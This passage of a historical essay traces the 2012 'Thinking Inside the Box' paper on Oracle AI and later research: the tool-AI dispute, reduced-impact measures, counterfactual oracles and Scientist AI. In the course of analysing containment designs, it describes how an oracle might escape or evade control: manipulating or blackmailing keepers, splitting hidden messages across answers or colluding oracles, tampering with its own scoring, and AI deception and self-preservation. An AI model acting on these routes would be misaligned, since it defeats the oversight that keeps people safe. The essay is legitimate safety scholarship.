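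The footnote on "AI-complete" suggests that nobody read the proofs very closely. It credits the term to Fanya Montalvo, but a reference to a 1988 paper by John Mallery appears between the words "by" and "analogy". Somebody evidently inserted the source into a finished sentence, and the authors, the referees and the publisher all missed the mistake.

### Who gets the credit

"Thinking Inside the Box" thanks thirteen people and cites five of them: Hanson, Ord, Shulman, Salamon and Yudkowsky. The other eight, among them Katja Grace and Owen Cotton-Barratt, appear only in the acknowledgements, so a reader can't tell what or how much any of them contributed.

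In his conference paper, Armstrong thanks eleven of the people acknowledged in the article, along with Sandberg, Bostrom and Müller. The article adds Jake Nebel and Owain Evans. They may have read a later version than the others did, and so could have suggested some of the changes, or they may equally have helped with parts of the article that the shorter conference paper lacks.

Almost nobody from the mailing lists and comment threads appears in the article under a recognisable name. "Thinking Inside the Box" does not cite or thank Hal Finney, Tim Tyler or Michael Wilson, who debated oracles with Bostrom on SL4 in 2005. There was no reason to credit someone like Shane, whose argument about goalless predictors the article leaves out.

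Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* is a more surprising omission. The article repeats several of its objections, including the one about effects too small to notice, and Yudkowsky is named in the acknowledgements. The reference list includes his early web papers, the AI-box page, the wiki page and the book chapter, but not this post, which attacks the oracle proposal at length. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom may have thought of the objections as common property after years of discussion, or heard them in conversation. Armstrong's own forum posts are missing from the list too.

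"Thinking Inside the Box" cites Sandberg's 2001 talk for the idea of balancing powerful AIs against one another, and Bostrom's "Predictions from Philosophy?" for the warning that a superintelligence might outwit its keepers. Both citations are fair as claims of priority, because the talk predates the 2008 thread where Aron, Shulman and Hanson argued about the idea, and Bostrom's paper is older than the AI-box games. But a reader who has only the article would conclude that the subject was developed mainly by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and would never learn how many of the objections had come from people arguing in public with one or the other.

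Later summaries have narrowed the credit further. LessWrong's wiki credits Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI" and refers readers to the article for the discussion of safety. FHI's page for *Thinking inside the box* lists Bostrom first and the other two after "w/" (with), probably because the entry came from a list of his own publications. This makes the lead author look like an assistant. The article credits Montalvo with "AI-complete" but doesn't identify who coined "Oracle AI" in any of its eight notes.

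### Superintelligence in philosophy journals

"Thinking Inside the Box" took up a subject that philosophers had already discussed. Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis," a 59-page article published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, discussed, among other things, whether people could contain a machine more intelligent than themselves. The same journal published a collection of replies in 2012.

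*Minds and Machines* had its own discussion that year. The special issue, Müller's *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (2012), opens with Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", followed by a paper by Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI. Dreyfus warned against the "first step fallacy", the belief that because the first step towards intelligent machines succeeded, the rest must be possible too. In his introduction, Müller called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable", whereas seven months earlier he had described it only as moving towards respectability.

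"Thinking Inside the Box" also cites Bostrom's paper, in its first footnote, for the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee safe motives. A philosopher who had never read a mailing list might well have challenged that claim, but the article had less need to defend it because Bostrom had spent fifteen pages on the subject in the same journal. The reference calls his paper "forthcoming", although it appeared in the May issue and the oracle article in the November one, which suggests that both were in production at about the same time.

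### The Singularity Institute's argument about journals

In 2011 people around the Singularity Institute (SIAI) were debating whether to publish in journals at all. Muehlhauser argued for it on LessWrong in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. His post had first referred to philosophy journals, and he explained that he had mixed them up because, to him, philosophy basically was cognitive science. Some readers took the post as an ultimatum, so he added a note saying that it was only advice and that he was writing a paper on Friendly AI for a journal himself.

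Supporters expected journals to bring money and credibility. They also thought academics would find it easier to cite an article than a web page, and that once an idea entered the academic literature, it might spread there without further help. One reader objected to the assumption that academic philosophy had to be full of jargon, and pointed out that Bostrom's articles on similar subjects were readable.

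*Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* covers the disadvantages of journal publication. Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise, and writers have to deal with biased reviewers and journals' resistance to new ideas. Yudkowsky's web pages and Bostrom's online preprints seemed to have attracted more attention than the journal versions. It was also easier to work with established academics, as Shulman was doing, because they had already learned to satisfy the journals.

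The oracle article fits that last suggestion well. Three Oxford researchers wrote it and dealt with the journal, while Shulman, Salamon and Yudkowsky helped in ways the acknowledgements don't specify. There is no sign that the institute planned this division of work, and Bostrom had been interested in oracles for years without prompting. Publishing in a journal also didn't keep the article off the web. The draft was on Sandberg's website by December 2011, and FHI later linked to a free copy on Bostrom's.

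Another participant in the debate feared that journals would restrict what people could say and force them into awkward wording. "Thinking Inside the Box" only partly supports the first worry. It recommends oracles more cautiously than the conference paper, but it still discusses gatekeepers with explosives, AIs confined in simulated computers, and an AI that commits mass murder by deleting people it has simulated in too much detail.

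## From May 2012: the tool AI dispute and later work on oracles

Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* thirteen days before *Minds and Machines* accepted "Thinking Inside the Box". He explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute. He thought its plan for a Friendly AI was too dangerous, and put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred what he called a tool AI, and complained that the institute had published almost nothing about the idea.

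### Tools, agents and oracles

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings. The software has no goal of its own about where he goes, so tricking him would serve no purpose.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and some alternatives. If the quantity is the number of malaria cases prevented, the agent starts draining swamps and the tool prints a plan for draining them. Karnofsky thought that programmers could freely choose the second step in any AI whose code kept the two steps separate.

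He said a tool had no wishes, so it was neither a hostile AI in a box nor an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. Some LessWrong readers thought the dispute over what "oracle" had always meant was irrelevant, because he was trying to describe a third kind of machine.

Karnofsky had used the word "oracle" differently a year earlier, when he and Tallinn discussed the idea in a phone call and a long series of emails. He then called his proposal a form of oracle (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He outlined a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants and reports the action with the highest score. He saw nothing in this program that would make it try to get more computers.

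Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, worried about the prediction step because any of the problems of general AI might be hidden inside it. He also showed how easily someone could turn the program into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly query it for the data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that his program would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because its users could get whatever they wanted. He didn't see how research on Friendly AI would help with that.

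Tallinn eventually summed up Karnofsky's view as more than 99% confidence that, barring some other catastrophe, the first general AI would be such a program, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes. Tallinn's own estimate was below 10%, and probably below 1%.

### Whether the article answers Karnofsky

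In his critique, Karnofsky complained that the Oxford article seemed to take for granted that an oracle is an "agent trapped in a box". Muehlhauser and Salamon had cited the article on the dangers of oracles in a 2012 overview.

Karnofsky was largely right. "Thinking Inside the Box" defines an oracle broadly enough to include his tool, but it assumes a utility function and doesn't argue that every powerful question-answerer must have one. The article's warnings about selfish owners, harmful truths and badly worded questions apply to a tool as much as to an oracle, but its warnings about manipulation apply only if something in the machine favours manipulative answers, which Karnofsky doubted.

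In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued about a similar machine, Shane's passive predictor, but only in blog comments. Muehlhauser, who read Karnofsky's critique before it appeared, conceded that the institute had not addressed tool AI in clear argumentative writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

By September 2012 Yudkowsky had published a long reply on LessWrong. He argued that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a Friendly AI. He then turned to the program that checks every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. If a plan has 50 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^50 plans, and a computer that checked a billion billion plans per second would need about 3 × 10^24 years. A real program has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants.

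Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. People took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. They did this by inventing methods unlike their natural way of planning. He concluded that a tool that outperformed people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much less predictable than a route planner.

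Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky had underestimated the second step, displaying the result. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible moves. The builders could require explanations that people understand, but then the program has to choose what people will believe. He borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program displays a prediction, with 99.999% confidence, that he will soon die. After reading it, the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

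In the comments, Karnofsky tried to apply his idea to AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could explain its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky wanted to use its predictions without letting it act. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own inputs, as ones and zeros, and that its users would have no idea what the programs inside it represented. Karnofsky answered that developers often build readable displays for software that doesn't work the way people think.

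Yudkowsky was right about AIXI, but that doesn't settle whether people could understand a more practical design. His stronger point was that a tool needs a good way to choose explanations. He also noted that much software acts without asking anyone, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix. This counts against Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool, but not against his claim that tools are safer.

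### Plans that people would not stop

Armstrong gave his own answer in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering. Its list of plans might begin with hundreds of ways to kill everyone, and might not include any plan that people would like. The list would still be useful, because the builders could see that the tool had misunderstood them and correct it.

But a real plan would look more like "fund that laboratory, send this email to this politician", so people would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the plan led. Armstrong thought writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. If the tool favours summaries that people will later agree were good, it might recommend a plan that ends by altering their minds so that they agree. The builders can't pick the best summary from a list the tool gives them, because they don't know what the summaries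 describe.

He also argued that the tool would favour plans people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. An agent could carry out a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. If a tool proposed that plan, people would stop following it after the first deaths, so it wouldn't work and the tool wouldn't recommend it. The tool's best plans might also involve using it again or building an agent.

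This depends on how the tool scores plans. Suppose an obviously cruel plan would score 10 points if people completed it, but they would stop it 90% of the time, scoring nothing. An equally harmful but attractive plan would score 6 points, and nobody would stop it. If the tool scores every plan as if people will complete it, the cruel plan ranks first, 10 to 6, and users can see the danger. If the tool predicts how people will react, the attractive plan ranks first, 6 to 1. One commenter made a similar distinction between scoring a plan and scoring the effects of showing it to someone.

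Karnofsky's program could in principle use the safer method, but its predictions would then be less accurate because they would ignore the people carrying out the plan. Armstrong thought a tool was slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, and that an oracle was more sensible to study. Another commenter complained that he had assumed a machine nobody could look inside, whereas people understand how a spam filter works even if they can't interpret all its numbers.

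### Measuring reduced impact

Armstrong was also looking for a way to keep an AI from changing the world much, whatever its goal. He apparently posted *The mathematics of reduced impact* on LessWrong by the end of February 2012, before Karnofsky's critique. In the post he imagines a master AI that writes the code for a second AI, which will make paperclips. A random event usually lets the code through but occasionally erases it. The master AI predicts the future in both cases and loses more points the more the two predictions differ. Its reward for paperclips stops growing at a thousand.

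Comparing every detail of the two futures doesn't work, because one contains the second AI and the other doesn't. Armstrong suggested grouping futures that look alike on a huge number of measurements, such as each country's income or the price of circus tickets. He compared this to the "proxy measure of human survival" in what he called "our Oracle AI article", an idea that his conference paper attributes to the 2011 draft.

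Suppose the only measurement is the world grain harvest. Without the second AI, the chances of a poor, ordinary and good harvest are 20%, 60% and 20%. If the AI makes a few paperclips, they are 21%, 59% and 20%, and the differences add up to 0.02. If it covers all farmland with factories, a poor harvest is certain and the differences add up to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6. A penalty on this total would rule out the factories but allow the paperclips.

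Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might use enormous power to hide its effects. He imagined an oracle whose answer makes its user sneeze, and the sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane from destroying Florida. To keep its impact low, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself.

Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict. A sneeze might decide whether a hurricane forms, but if the AI can't foresee that, its estimate of the hurricane's probability doesn't change. Another commenter gave an example of an effect that an AI could foresee, in which its one-word answer might complete a proof that leads physicists to a new source of energy.

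Christiano suggested measuring only what happens outside the box during the first hour. The keepers would then destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read the answer after the hour ended. But this leaves the answer's effects out of the measurement. Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal was more than an AI whose goals cover only the next hour, which gives a short answer and is then blown up. Christiano described the proposal as a way to formalise "stay in the box" and was more doubtful than Armstrong that a low-impact AI could do useful work.

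Armstrong kept trying, and in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) he and Levinstein looked for a general definition of low impact that would be safe even if the AI had a dangerous goal. Armstrong also suggested a way for low-impact AIs to do something important, such as aiming a laser at an asteroid. Two AIs would each supply one coordinate and assume that the other's would be scrambled. Each would expect the laser to miss, so it could give the right coordinate without expecting to change anything.

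Victoria Krakovna, who studies impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. For example, emptying a bucket of water hardly matters unless somebody needs what is in it. Impact measures therefore need some of the knowledge about human values that Armstrong had hoped to avoid specifying.

### The oracle in "Superintelligence"

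Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Tallinn had described the first three categories to Karnofsky in May 2011, before the article was printed, and credited Bostrom's forthcoming book.

Bostrom thought boxing suited an oracle better than a genie, which has to act, and hardly suited a sovereign at all. People could also use an oracle they didn't trust, by asking for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. But an oracle would answer a selfish operator's questions, whereas a well-designed sovereign might protect people from him.

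The book also discusses tool AI, which the article had left out. Bostrom argued that software that searches widely enough for solutions can be dangerous even without a goal of its own. He described an experiment in which researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more powerful search might find a plan that met the user's request just as unexpectedly. Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to have software start behaving like one by accident.

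This fills much of the gap Karnofsky found in the article. It shows how a machine without wishes could recommend something disastrous, but it doesn't show that such a machine would try to deceive anyone.

### An oracle that expects no readers

Armstrong (2016) returned to oracles in *Three Oracle designs*, which announced a draft about getting useful answers from an AI without giving it a reason to manipulate people. The counterfactual oracle became the best known of the three designs. It develops his 2010 suggestion, based on utility indifference, that an oracle should answer as though nobody would read its answer.

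In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. They also assume that it can affect the world only through its answers. This is a version of the paper that other writers list under the spelling "O'Rorke".

Suppose the keepers want to know a company's profit next year. The procedure is as follows:

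1. The oracle writes down a prediction.
2. A random event, which the oracle can't influence, decides whether anyone will see it. There is a small chance that the prediction stays hidden.
3. If it isn't hidden, the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the prediction.
4. If it is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the year to end, compares the prediction with the actual profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

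If F is the profit, o is the prediction and E is the event that hides it, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10, predicting the average, 7, costs 9 points either way. Predicting 4 costs nothing or 36, an average of 18.

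The oracle gets no reward for a prediction that persuades readers to release it, because it gets a reward only when nobody reads the prediction. Its best strategy is to report the profit it would expect if nobody saw the prediction. The keepers usually do see the prediction, and they benefit because the oracle had to choose its answer before the random event.

The main drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, its profit was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

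The keepers also have to find out the right answer when the prediction is hidden. If they ask whether a treatment works, they must be prepared to test it without the oracle's advice. They cannot ask a second oracle once the first answer is hidden, because the first might predict that people will read the second's answer, and it would then be predicting a world that an oracle had influenced. The oracle would also have a reason to tamper with the automatic scoring if it could.

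The design also suits forecasts better than plans. An oracle can predict next year's rainfall on the assumption that nobody will hear the prediction, but a plan for governing a country can be tested only if somebody follows it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a list of safe answers, as "Thinking Inside the Box" had suggested. They add that the oracle should care only about its reward for the current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Two oracles could also split a message between them. If five bits are safe but the question has 1,024 possible answers, and so needs ten bits, asking two oracles for five bits each would let them do this. The keepers would have to check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second.

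People read these answers, so the keepers need to choose their questions carefully. If they ask which share will rise most, the oracle might choose one that rises because the oracle named it. To find out which research project is best, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better.

### Scientist AI

The hope for a machine that only answers questions returned in February 2025, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025). One part of the system would form theories that explain its data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer.

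Bengio and his colleagues want to build a machine without motives, whereas "Thinking Inside the Box" discusses how to control an oracle's motives. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could only calculate answers. They count a chess program as having a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to estimate probabilities from observations has no such preference, unless its builders penalize one kind of error more than another.

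It would also average over theories instead of choosing one. If two theories explained the data equally well, and one implied an 80% chance that a drug would cause harm while the other implied no chance, the system would report 40%. People could use such estimates to block risky actions by other AIs.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to ask the AI about imaginary worlds in which its answer has no effect, and cite Armstrong and O'Rorke for this idea. They admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Tallinn had warned of this in 2011.

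On LessWrong, a critic replying to the announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the paper drew the line between agents and other systems too sharply, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. The critic also thought that questions about imaginary worlds would fail if AIs colluded, and that a superintelligence might find several theories that fit all the data and choose the one whose answers it preferred.

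One defender replied that the danger depends on training. An AI that learns by trying to raise a company's share price over several years will almost certainly become an agent if it becomes competent, but one scored only on its answers, and not on what they cause, is much less likely to. The defender accepted that people could build an agent around such a system, but thought it mattered that they could choose not to. This argument is a good reason to prefer scoring an AI only on its answers, though that doesn't guarantee the AI will have no goals.

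Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises a different problem. People who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't read it describes the wrong world. But if the oracle takes into account how reading the answer will affect what people do, several answers may be correct, as with the prediction about the shaky bank, and the oracle decides what happens by choosing among them.

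Heitzig proposed that the oracle use a fixed rule to report a range. The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, adds what would happen if people read that outcome as a prediction, and continues until nothing new appears. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the company makes 6 without a prediction, 7.8 if people read "6" and 8.88 if they read "7.8". The figures approach 10.5, the one prediction that comes true when published, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle would report "6 to 10.5". The rule leaves the oracle no choice about what to report, but a wide range may not help someone who has to make a decision.

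### Answering and acting

Karnofsky expected people to use powerful AI as a tool because nearly all software already worked that way. The first general AI systems to become popular did mostly answer questions. But developers then connected the same kind of model to programs that carry out its suggestions, much as Tallinn had described. Bengio and his colleagues note that even a language model trained only to continue human text can pursue a goal this way. The program gives the model the goal, prompts it for what a person with that goal would do next, carries out that action and gives the model the result.

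Whether a system answers or acts therefore depends partly on what people connect it to. Training also matters, because companies usually go on to train their models to please users or complete tasks, and this can give the models goals even when they only produce text. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited lecture at the machine learning conference ICLR, Bengio warned that deception and self-preservation had become more common as AI systems got better at reasoning and planning. A model with such tendencies is closer to the article's oracle than to Karnofsky's tool, even if it is only answering a question.

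Bengio has since moved towards agents himself. In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 16 April 2026, he said he had put too much emphasis on predictors that could serve as safe oracles, when the world was demanding agents. He now plans to build an agent from an honest predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and choose accordingly. He says he can prove that the predictor is safe under certain conditions, and that similar mathematics covers the agent. The proofs cover only what the AI does of its own accord, so people could still misuse it. Critics doubt that the method will work as well in practice as in theory, or arrive in time to matter.

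### What later writers took from the article

"Thinking Inside the Box" was first cited before the journal had accepted it. Muehlhauser and Salamon used it to support a single sentence saying that an AI that only answers questions has dangers of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke cited it for the ways an oracle might get free, including blackmail, bribery and pretending to be kind. Neither work cites it for its recommendation to study oracles.

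Armstrong continued to follow that recommendation. In July 2019, seven years after he asked LessWrong for safe questions, he offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle.

Recent work on AI without goals draws more on Armstrong's later designs than on the 2012 article. Heitzig cites Armstrong and O'Rorke, not the 2012 article, for the idea of keeping an AI safe by letting it only answer questions.
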